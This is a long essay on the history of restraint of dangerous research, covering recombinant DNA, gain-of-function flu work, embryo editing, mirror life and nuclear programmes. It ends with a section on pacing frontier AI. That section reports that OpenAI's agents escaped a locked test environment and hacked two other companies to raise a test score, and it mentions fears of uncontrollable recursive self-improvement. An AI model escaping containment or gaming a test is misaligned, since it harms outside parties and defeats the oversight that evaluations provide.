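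Two ideas helped them agree. The first was to grade experiments by risk instead of arguing about all of them together. The second came from the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner, who proposed breeding weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Later federal rules required that, for one class of these strains, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive in the environment. If a laboratory spilled a billion of them, about ten would survive:

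1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported the conference's conclusion that most research should proceed, with containment matched to the estimated risk. The four levels of containment ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. Some experiments still had to wait, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

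On the last evening, the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident and that the Department of Labor could regulate laboratories as workplaces. Berg recalled that they "put the fear of God into the audience". One of the lawyers, Alex Capron, recalled another warning, that less well-informed people would step in if scientists did not take the lead (*50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, Connecticut Public, 2025). In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), the zoologist and historian Matthew Cobb says he thinks most participants accepted rules because they feared harsher ones from the federal government.

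The threat of regulation explains the Asilomar agreement better than it explains the original pause. In July 1974 there were no bills to head off, and Berg had already dropped one of his own experiments because a colleague was worried about it. By 1975 Watson, who had signed the letter, wanted the pause lifted with or without guidelines, and the lawyers' warnings gave people who were tired of the pause a reason to accept limits.

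The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, then turned the statement into detailed guidelines. It could not regulate anyone, but it funded most of the research and could withhold money. Its committee's first full draft was looser than the Asilomar statement. Berg objected, 48 biologists signed a protest, and the committee tightened the rules in December 1975. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, also insisted on consulting the public, which some scientists disliked. The guidelines appeared on 23 June 1976. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, later extended them to companies by having the Food and Drug Administration refuse products whose makers had not followed them.

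By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission, made up mostly of nonscientists, to license laboratories. Berg and many others lobbied against the bills, and Berg drafted a new letter reporting that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. Kennedy withdrew support for his bill, and none of the others passed. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages until they became voluntary in 1981. Scientists had adopted their rules partly because they feared legislation, and could then cite them as a reason not to legislate.

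### The citizens' board in Cambridge

On the evening the NIH published its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a containment laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. Mayor Alfred Vellucci suggested that the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published by a group of radical scientists who had helped raise the alarm, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest levels of physical containment, P3 and P4. It also set up a board to review the research.

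The city manager rejected suggestions that he appoint supporters and opponents of the research along with some neutral citizens. He chose nine people, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist, but no research scientists. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard testimony from at least 35 people for 75 hours and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 they unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Matthew Meselson, by now chairman of his Harvard department, and the biologist George Wald disagreed about the research, but both were impressed by the board's work, according to The Harvard Crimson.

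The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, which failed. He then voted with the other councillors, 9–0, for the board's recommendations. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required all recombinant DNA research in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever funded it. It prohibited experiments that needed more than P3 containment with weakened bacteria, required laboratories to monitor workers for escaped organisms, and allowed the city to fine violators $200 a day or close their premises.

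The citizens did not find the scientists' technical judgement badly wrong. They mainly turned conditions attached to federal grants into law and added protection for people who worked in the laboratories or lived near them. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler says that scientists "had not considered urban public health" before the dispute. Like the scientists who wrote the rules at Asilomar, the board knew what might happen if it failed. Aidinoff and Kaiser note in *Issues in Science and Technology* that it worked under the threat of a complete ban.

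Admirers of the board also claim that it helped Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. An opinion article in the Observer argues that companies settled there because the rules were clear. The ordinance did not keep them out, but Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, and Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded in 1976, prospered in California, where the ordinance did not apply.

### What the scientists left off the agenda

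The best-known criticism of Asilomar is that the scientists narrowed the question to suit themselves. *CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, observes that the organisers left ethics and deliberate misuse off the agenda and concentrated on keeping organisms inside the laboratory. Treating the problem as one of containment made molecular biologists the natural people to solve it, and made anyone with a different worry seem not to understand the science. Senator Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), said that the scientists had discussed "the means, not the ends".

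Some of the omissions look serious in hindsight. Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret biological weapons programme. He also reports that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method. Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the meeting. If the public had known, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves might have looked like a way to protect an investment.

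It is harder to show that a broader meeting would have produced better results. A debate about weapons is unlikely to have stopped a programme that continued despite the Biological Weapons Convention. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha link the later fights over genetically modified crops to Asilomar's failure to discuss releasing organisms outdoors. But farmers and consumers also objected to patents and corporate control of food, and would probably have done so whatever the 1975 meeting had discussed. The criticism is stronger as a point about authority. People who wanted to do the research decided which of its consequences to consider, and their neighbours had a say only after a city council intervened.

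*Taking responsibility* (2025), which Hurlbut wrote for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, argues that this kind of self-regulation preserved scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually created "reactive distrust". *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a post on the blog Making Science Public, says more mildly that the scientists performed responsibility in public before anyone could impose it on them. Watson, by contrast, objected to the moratorium itself, which he called in 1977 a "silly emotional response" of which scientists should be ashamed.

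David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said for the anniversary that "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did." Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, told Connecticut Public that putting the experts in a room had been completely appropriate because so few people were doing the work. But he no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide, and he finds it hard to imagine such a meeting succeeding again now that genetic tools are cheap and widespread.

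The anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, was partly a response to the critics. The historian Luis Campos and his fellow organisers invited more than 300 people, including social scientists, artists and 60 young researchers (Cernea Clark, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, 2025). Civil society groups still disputed the meeting's right to make policy proposals (GMWatch, *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025). The participants published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only about a tenth of them. Cobb, who attended, thinks the meeting covered too many subjects to reach a single conclusion. The narrow scope of the 1975 meeting had helped it succeed. It could settle its question by a vote largely because its organisers had excluded most others.

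### Bird flu and the return of the state

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out the details, and in January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments.

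Berg's committee had called for restraint before most of the dangerous work began, but the flu researchers paused after two teams had already succeeded. They said they wanted time to explain the work's benefits and to let governments consider their policies, and they never suggested giving the work up. After about a year, in January 2013, they announced that the pause was over, except in countries, including the United States, that had not yet decided on their rules.

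The US government imposed the next pause. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had several laboratory accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. That October, the Obama administration stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists had called for limits on such work, while many virologists defended it. The NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, after the government set up a special review for risky proposals.

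In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that the accidents and the funding moratorium seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but they think the history of the DNA guidelines shows that self-regulation is feasible. That history supports their case less than it might, because the NIH used its funding to enforce those guidelines too.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and suspended it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. By then the argument was about Covid-19 as well as flu. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, consider a laboratory escape of the virus a credible concern, while Cobb says it is a mistake to blame gain-of-function research for the pandemic. Politicians led this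 second halt, and many of the researchers it affected opposed it. Both halts worked mainly through federal grants, so neither was a general ban on privately funded work.

### Heritable genome editing after He Jiankui

CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it practical to edit human embryos. Any changes could pass to the resulting child's descendants. In March 2015 Baltimore, Berg and others proposed a worldwide moratorium on using it to make heritable changes. A 1997 European convention had already prohibited such changes in the countries that ratified it.

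In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had told several scientists abroad about his plans. Some advised him against it, but none raised a public alarm. His colleagues condemned him almost unanimously, but only after the twins were born. Their condemnation may have discouraged imitators.

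Scientists could do little more than condemn He Jiankui, but in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. Some leading scientists also turned to governments. In March 2019 a group from seven countries, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, proposed that nations publicly commit to a temporary moratorium. International summits, the latest in 2023, have continued to oppose the practice, and Cobb notes that it is illegal in most countries.

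### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. Their DNA is right-handed, for instance, and they build proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria mostly work by fitting the shapes of molecules, so they might not work against it, and it could spread with little to stop it.

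Nobody has made a mirror cell, and in December 2024 dozens of scientists warned in the journal Science against making one. Some of them were giving up their own project. The lead author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been one of four principal investigators on a large federal grant to work towards a mirror cell. Supporters of the warning have since met in Manchester and at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, and planned another meeting in Singapore. The lawyer Rahul Matthan reported in a 2026 column in Mint that the moratorium had held so far.

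The pause on mirror cells has also been fairly easy to keep, because researchers are still a long way from making one and have not had to give up a working technique. Single mirror molecules would be harder to give up, because they may be useful as medicines. But anyone who keeps making larger and more complicated ones will also be making parts for a mirror cell, so the scientists will have to agree on where to stop.

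### Five conditions for a pause that holds

Matthan's column names five conditions that made the mirror-life pause possible, mainly to argue that artificial intelligence meets none of them. The other three cases provide a check on the list:

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | H5N1, 2012 | Heritable editing, 2015–2018 | Mirror life, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The field agrees that the harm could not be contained | No, many expected containment to work | No, the researchers defended their safeguards | No, the main fears were about children and their descendants | Yes |
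| No commercial money has gone into the dangerous capability | Mostly, though universities had sought a patent | Yes | Mostly, since investors were interested in treating patients | Yes |
| The community is small enough to coordinate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No state has staked its competitive position on the work | Not openly, though the Soviet Union had a secret programme | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pioneers will give up their own work | For a time | For a time | Most would, but He would not | Yes |
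| *What happened* | *Most work resumed after about seven months, under rules* | *Work resumed after about a year, and the government later stepped in* | *One scientist broke ranks and the state punished him* | *No known breach by 2026* |

Matthan suggests that scientists might still be working towards mirror life if any of the five conditions had been missing. One case cannot establish that, and four cases are still too few by Fearon's formula (4 − 5 − 1 = −2). The table does show that scientists can pause without meeting every condition, because in 1974 and 2012 they stopped work on dangers that many of them thought they could contain. That belief seems to have affected how long they stopped. Researchers who trust their containment have an obvious point at which to resume, whereas nobody has proposed a laboratory safe enough for mirror bacteria.

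The size of the community probably matters most to whether everyone complies. Berg could telephone a large share of the people able to do his experiments, and many of them depended on the same few funders and journals. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and a single scientist broke the consensus on embryos. Commercial money had less time to affect these cases, but the patent dispute over CRISPR shows how quickly it can arrive. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha mention predictions of more than a billion dollars in royalties. Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality.

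The list leaves out public funders, who helped in most of these cases. Scientists can start a pause within weeks, before officials understand the problem, and without a treaty or vote. But the pause breaks down when a scientist in the field refuses to comply, or when its own supporters decide they have waited long enough. A funder can then refuse a grant, and a court can punish someone who goes ahead anyway. Scientists managed the first few months of restraint on recombinant DNA largely on their own, but they needed the NIH to make their rules last.

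No researcher has yet defied calls for restraint on mirror life as He Jiankui did on human embryo editing. Making a mirror bacterium would probably take years of work and a great deal of money, which would give colleagues and funders more time to notice than they had in 2018. That advantage will shrink as the techniques get cheaper. Some of the people who knew about He's plans also had time to act, but they treated the plans as a matter for scientists to settle privately.

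## Comparisons across many countries and programmes

Biologists' self-imposed pauses and the treaties on missile defence and ozone are too few to distinguish between the possible causes of restraint. Nuclear weapons offer a larger sample, because dozens of governments have considered building them. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan was surprised that scholars had done so little to compare rival explanations for those governments' choices. Several political scientists have since tried to do so by counting cases, but their results depend heavily on what they chose to count.

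### Rulers who obstructed their own bombs

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans counts 17 dedicated nuclear weapons projects. All seven that began between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Only three of the ten since 1970 succeeded, and those took 17 years on average. These figures are surprising because later projects could learn from earlier ones. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) discusses the book and includes Hymans's reply to his critics. McAllister quotes another book's claim that any well-industrialised society with enough determination could get the bomb in less than three years.

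| Project began | Succeeded | Had not succeeded when Hymans wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s–1960s | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India | None |
| 1970 onwards | South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea | Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq, Syria, Iran |

The decline is unlikely to be a coincidence. Ten of the 17 projects succeeded. If the starting date had made no difference, the chance that all seven early projects would be among those ten is about 6 in 1,000:

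(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11) ≈ 0.006

Hymans attributes the decline to management. He argues that scientists and engineers build bombs efficiently when a government gives them ample resources, lets them control their own work and wins their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Governments differ in how well they can keep a ruler from interfering. In what Hymans calls a "Weberian legal-rational" state, after the sociologist Max Weber, rules and professional officials limit what a leader can do on a whim. In a "neo-patrimonial" state, the ruler treats the government more like personal property. Real countries fall between the two, and most of the later projects were in countries closer to the neo-patrimonial end.

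Iraq is his main example, as Hibbs recounts in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want* (2013). During the 1980s Iraqi scientists slowly made progress with electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. In May 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, took over the project and abruptly switched it to gas centrifuges. He bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny, and intimidated the scientists with impossible deadlines. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel launched a crash programme. By the end of the war in 1991, Iraq had spent ten years and a billion dollars, and the centrifuges had produced no enriched uranium.

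Hymans's other cases of failure are similar. Juan Perón, Argentina's president after the Second World War, alienated his country's physicists and put his faith in Ronald Richter, an Austrian fraudster who claimed to know nuclear secrets. In Yugoslavia, Josip Broz Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's test in 1974, but many of the country's best scientists had already left for the West. China's programme, by contrast, succeeded. Mao Zedong wanted the bomb badly, but General Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists from the political interference common elsewhere in Mao's government, and they tested a bomb in 1964.

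If Hymans is right, some of the world's nuclear restraint was unintended, and the people who did most to prevent an Iraqi bomb were among those who most wanted one. Scientists matter in his account because rulers needed their willing cooperation and could not get it by giving orders. But he does not claim that scientists withheld it to keep the world safe. As with wartime Germany, the absence of a bomb is not evidence that anyone refused to build one.

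### How much mismanagement explains

Gaurav Kampani, one of the reviewers, accepts that management matters but doubts that political leaders were to blame. Saddam left his nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still came nowhere near a bomb. Kampani puts much of the blame on the scientist in charge, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who restricted the sharing of information among his staff and rejected a proven design for the separation equipment. Iraq was also short of skilled workers and industry. Kampani doubts that Saddam's style of rule ruined the nuclear project, because Iraq succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons under the same ruler. He also thinks Mao's bomb project faced more political interference than Saddam's.

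Kampani concludes that neo-patrimonial rule is "a necessary but insufficient condition for program failure". Hymans accepts this as a nice summary of his argument, saying that institutions create strong tendencies but exceptional people such as Nie can overcome them. On Iraq, he answers that Saddam always had a grip on his scientists but that political control became suffocating only under Kamel. This does not account for the six years before Kamel, which Jafar's decisions and Iraq's weak industry probably explain better than Saddam's meddling does.

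Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer, finds that the argument about institutions fits some of the successes poorly. The Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial but ran the second most efficient project in history. The United States ran the most efficient one, although it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. Hymans's book gave the correlation between government capacity and project efficiency as 0.77, but he later corrected it to −0.57. (The sign is presumably negative because he measured efficiency by how long a project took.) A correlation of that size accounts for about a third of the variation:

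0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.32

Hymans says that the relationship is still statistically significant, but he calls the index very crude and relies mainly on his case studies.

Fuhrmann's other main objection is that Hymans dismisses leaders' determination too quickly. The speed of the Manhattan Project is hard to explain without the Second World War, and Brazil's project may have drifted because the country needed a bomb less as its security improved. Hymans answers that he studied only states that "pursued" the bomb and left out the larger group that merely "explored" it, so all the leaders in his sample were fairly committed. He adds that Mao's enthusiasm both helped and harmed the Chinese project.

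That is a reasonable way to study efficiency, but it excludes most deliberate restraint because it doesn't count governments that investigated the bomb and decided against it. Even among the seven projects that didn't produce a bomb, several ended for reasons other than bad management. The United States pressed South Korea to stop in the 1970s, Brazil's president shut down the military's work in 1990, Libya gave up its project in 2003 after negotiating with Britain and the United States, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Poor management may have contributed by slowing the projects enough to give diplomats or bombers time to stop them.

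Comparing projects before and after 1970 is also difficult because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force that year. Any difference between the two periods may therefore be partly due to the treaty. More statistics may not settle how much effect it had. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that studies of the question have reached different results.

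Michael Chase, the third reviewer, concludes from the book that well-run countries such as Japan and South Korea could probably build a bomb quickly if they chose to, so their restraint has to be deliberate rather than a result of incompetence.

### Leaders who had once been rebels

In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) try to measure the influence of individual leaders more directly by asking whether those who once took part in a rebellion are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They expect former rebels to value national independence highly, distrust allies' promises of protection and take more risks. Their examples include Charles de Gaulle, who rebelled against France's wartime government, and Mao.

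The study covers 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. Each observation is one leader in one year, so the three Indian prime ministers who served in 1964 are counted separately. Former rebels make up about 36 per cent of the observations. In about 3 per cent of observations, the leader's country was actively trying to build a bomb. These observations cover 41 leaders in 16 countries, and the authors coded 29 of the 41 as former rebels.

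Fuhrmann and Horowitz use logistic regression, a method for estimating how various factors change the odds of an event. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) If the coefficient for rebel experience is *b*, former rebels have *e* to the power *b* times the odds of otherwise similar leaders, where *e* is about 2.718. The authors ran the comparison in several ways:

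| Comparison | Observations | Coefficient for rebel experience | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling only for time without pursuing a bomb | 8,710 | 1.607 | 5 |
| Also controlling for wealth, alliances, neighbours, type of government and other factors | 6,949 | 2.089 | 8 |
| Comparing leaders of the same country | 621 | 2.325 | 10 |
| Using one observation per leader | 1,175 | 1.439 | 4 |

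With the full set of controls, a typical leader without a rebel past has about a 4 per cent chance of pursuing a bomb in a given year. Multiplying the odds by eight raises this to about 25 per cent:

0.04 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.042

0.042 × 8.1 ≈ 0.34

0.34 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 0.25

In *Rebel With A Bomb*, a summary of their published article, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) say that former rebels are five times more likely than similar leaders to pursue nuclear weapons. They estimate that Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory, had a 9 per cent probability of seeking a bomb in 1994, and that the probability would have been 38 per cent under a former rebel. Both percentages are higher than they would be for most leaders, because the calculation assumes no previous years in office without a bomb programme, and leaders who start one tend to do so early.

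Countries do not choose their leaders at random, and one that has just been through an occupation or a civil war may want both a rebel leader and a bomb. Comparing the same country under different leaders partly addresses this problem, but a country's situation can change along with its leader. The thousands of observations also come from few decisions. French and Yugoslav leaders account for 14 of the 29 rebels who pursued a bomb, and most of them inherited a programme from another rebel. The relationship held when Fuhrmann and Horowitz left out France and when they counted only the leaders who started programmes.

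*Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?* (Park, 2023) supports their general point. It studied 1,400 leaders over the same years and also found that personality and experience affect nuclear decisions. But the two studies must share most of their leaders, so Park's is not fully independent. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell, 2016) gives good reason for caution about the whole field. It found that most of the factors scholars had proposed do not explain past proliferation well, and that even fewer help to predict it.

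These studies are evidence that it matters which politician is in office. They do not show that politicians matter more than scientists, because Fuhrmann and Horowitz did not measure what scientists advised. They are also better evidence about who starts a nuclear programme than about who holds one back. Most of the leaders who never pursued a bomb led countries with little prospect of building one, so they had nothing to restrain.

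### Protest and American arms control

Jeffrey Knopf has compared cases to measure the public's influence on US decisions to seek arms talks. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) argues that earlier research treated domestic politics mainly as an obstacle to agreement, or assumed that the public merely reacted to its leaders. His statistical test found that protest was a significant source of these decisions. In a book published the same year, he combined the test with histories of the campaigns against nuclear testing, missile defence and the arms race of the 1980s. The histories are useful because a statistical relationship alone cannot show whether officials were responding to protesters or to the international tensions that had alarmed the protesters.

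Two decades later, Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, summarised his findings on each stage of policymaking. Protest can have a large effect on the agenda. In the early 1980s, the nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals. It did not win a freeze, but the Reagan administration, which had wanted to modernise its weapons first, began talks earlier than planned. Protest can also push a particular proposal up the agenda. President Eisenhower preferred other ideas to a nuclear test ban, but American and foreign protests led his administration to give a ban priority.

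Knopf found that protesters had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began. They could matter again at ratification, when a president needed help to win over the Senate. The 1963 test ban fits this pattern well, but the ABM Treaty fits it less closely because worried constituents may have influenced its terms indirectly, through senators who controlled the funding.

Knopf took part in the freeze movement as a student and later, as an intern, helped organise opposition to a new missile. His finding that protesters rarely influenced the terms is more convincing because he might have hoped to find otherwise. But all this evidence comes from one country, mostly during the Cold War, and the effect of protest is hard to separate from that of scientists such as Linus Pauling, who gave the movement many of its facts. The effect may also depend on which party is in power. Heaney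 finds that the Democratic Party may be more responsive to antinuclear protest than the Republican Party, although a Republican president did respond to the freeze movement.

How long an agreement lasts can depend on terms that protesters seldom influence. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, assembled data on 43 negotiations and agreements, including some that failed. She found that agreements tend to last longer when they contain a wide range of provisions, including measures that build confidence between the parties. The diplomats who draft such provisions may therefore deserve some of the credit for lasting restraint.

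### Two deliberate reversals

Sweden and South Africa both chose to give up nuclear weapons. Sweden argued about the matter in public for more than a decade and stopped before it had built a bomb, while South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them in secret.

Sweden belonged to no alliance. Its new defence research institute, FOA, began to study atomic weapons in 1945. In 1954 the head of the armed forces, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Sweden to have them. The Conservatives and many Liberals agreed with him, but the governing Social Democrats were divided. Tage Erlander, the prime minister, at first leaned towards a bomb. His foreign minister, Östen Undén, and the party's women's federation firmly opposed it.

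Erlander held his party together by putting off the decision. In 1958 his government refused to pay for weapons design but allowed FOA to study how to protect the country from a nuclear attack. The two kinds of research overlapped, because predicting what a bomb will do requires understanding how it works. FOA's scientists did a good deal of research that would have been useful for building one. They were helping the government keep its options open, and most of them were not campaigning for restraint.

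The delay weakened the case for a Swedish bomb. Campaigners organised against it, and public opinion moved from an almost even split to clear opposition. Military officers realised that nuclear weapons would compete with aircraft and ships for money. The United States also discouraged a bomb and was willing to supply reactor technology for peaceful use. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and gave up the option.

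Without the opposition inside his party, Erlander might well have approved a weapons programme in the late 1950s, when support for one was strongest. Undén and the women's federation therefore deserve much of the credit for the delay. They deserve less credit for the final decision, because by 1968 few people in power still wanted a bomb.

South Africa's scientists first studied nuclear explosives for civil uses such as mining, and in the 1970s the government of John Vorster approved a weapons programme. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to end the weapons programme. Technicians took the bombs apart while Wynand Mouton, a nuclear physicist from outside the programme, checked their work. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

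De Klerk said that the weapons had lost their purpose because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was ending. Sceptics suspect that his government wanted to keep the bombs from the African National Congress, which was likely to win a free election. These motives are compatible, and de Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation. His predecessor, P. W. Botha, kept the bombs after the December 1988 agreement on Cuban withdrawal, which suggests that the change of president mattered. But Botha was ill and left office within nine months, so he had little time to reconsider.

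Scientists and protesters could hardly have led de Klerk's decision to end South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, because the public did not know the programme existed. He has one of the strongest personal claims of any politician to have ended a weapons programme, although a president who meant to preserve white rule would have had less reason to do so. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's statistics do not cover his decision, because their data exclude countries once they have built a bomb.

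### Why one survey finds 17 programmes and another more than 30

Hymans's list of 17 projects matches Fuhrmann and Horowitz's list of 16 countries, except that Hymans includes Syria, which Fuhrmann and Horowitz's data source did not count as pursuing a bomb. Matthijs Maas, in his survey of abandoned technologies for Verfassungsblog, counted 31 to 38 programmes because he included those that governments only considered. Sweden fits Maas's definition but not Hymans's.

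The definition has a large effect on how common restraint appears to be. By Hymans's count, ten countries succeeded in building a bomb. If the same ten are the only successes in Maas's count, and if each country had one programme, the shares that ended without a bomb are:

Hymans: 7 ÷ 17 ≈ 41%

Maas, lower figure: 21 ÷ 31 ≈ 68%

Maas, higher figure: 28 ÷ 38 ≈ 74%

Even these shares leave out the clearest case of nuclear disarmament. Hymans counts South Africa as a success because its project produced bombs, but a historian of restraint would be more interested in the country's later decision to give them up.

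The result also depends on how projects are dated. Hymans places Yugoslavia's project after 1970, but Fuhrmann and Horowitz date Tito's first attempt to 1953–1962. If Yugoslavia moves to the earlier group, seven of eight early projects succeeded instead of seven of seven, and three of nine later ones instead of three of ten. The probability of a gap at least this large, assuming that a project's period made no difference to its success, rises from about 6 in 1,000 to about 36 in 1,000. The decline would still be striking, but the result is not firm if one disputed date can change it that much.

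The choice of cases also affects who gets credit for restraint. Among governments that were determined to build a bomb, restraint seems to come mostly from bad management or foreign pressure. A broader sample includes governments like Sweden's, where parties, ministers and advisers had a chance to stop a programme before it had much support. It also includes governments that were never very interested in a bomb, and nobody deserves much credit for restraining them.

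Maas's examples from other technologies make it harder still to divide the credit between scientists and politicians. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early computer network. Conflicts of interest among senior officials ended work on French hovertrains. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Committees and agency managers seem to have made many of these decisions. Maas wanted to show that restraint is possible, so he did not measure how common each cause was.

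Missing records can also affect who gets the credit. Historians of the Swedish programme have parliamentary debates, party reports and newspaper articles, so they can identify many people who influenced the outcome. South African officials destroyed many of their programme's documents before de Klerk's announcement, so historians rely heavily on what he and a few colleagues said later. De Klerk may look more important than Erlander partly because less evidence survives about the other people involved in South Africa.

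A government that considered building a bomb for a few months and dropped the idea after one discouraging memo from scientists may not appear in any of these counts. If such memos were common and ministers followed them, scientists would deserve more credit than they now get, but the memos made little difference if the ministers had already lost interest.

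## Who is trying to lead restraint in AI, and who should

The people now trying to restrain artificial intelligence mostly do so in public, through open letters, essays and bills, whereas some past decisions against dangerous technologies left no records. They worry most about "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build these models and increasingly use them to help build the next ones. If a model could design its successor with no human involvement, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement, progress might become too fast for anyone to check. The result could be superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities and that people might be unable to control. Employees, company heads and legislators have proposed ways to slow this progress, and each group has asked another to do part of the work.

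### Letters from researchers and employees

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk signed it, according to reallyducksoup (2025). The companies carried on. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, and he compares studying them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Amodei had a company to defend, but the history of recombinant DNA partly supports him. The biologists who stopped work in 1974 had a specific problem to solve during their pause, which was how to contain their organisms.

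In October 2025 the institute went much further, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Either scientists or the public could have kept such a ban in place by withholding their support, but the signatories had no power to impose one.

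The next appeal came from inside the companies. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. A week later, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

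akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories on the first day. By the next day there were more than 1,200, including senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Leo Szilard's petition of 1945 had 69 signatures and probably never reached President Truman. OpenAI, by contrast, endorsed its employees' letter as a company.

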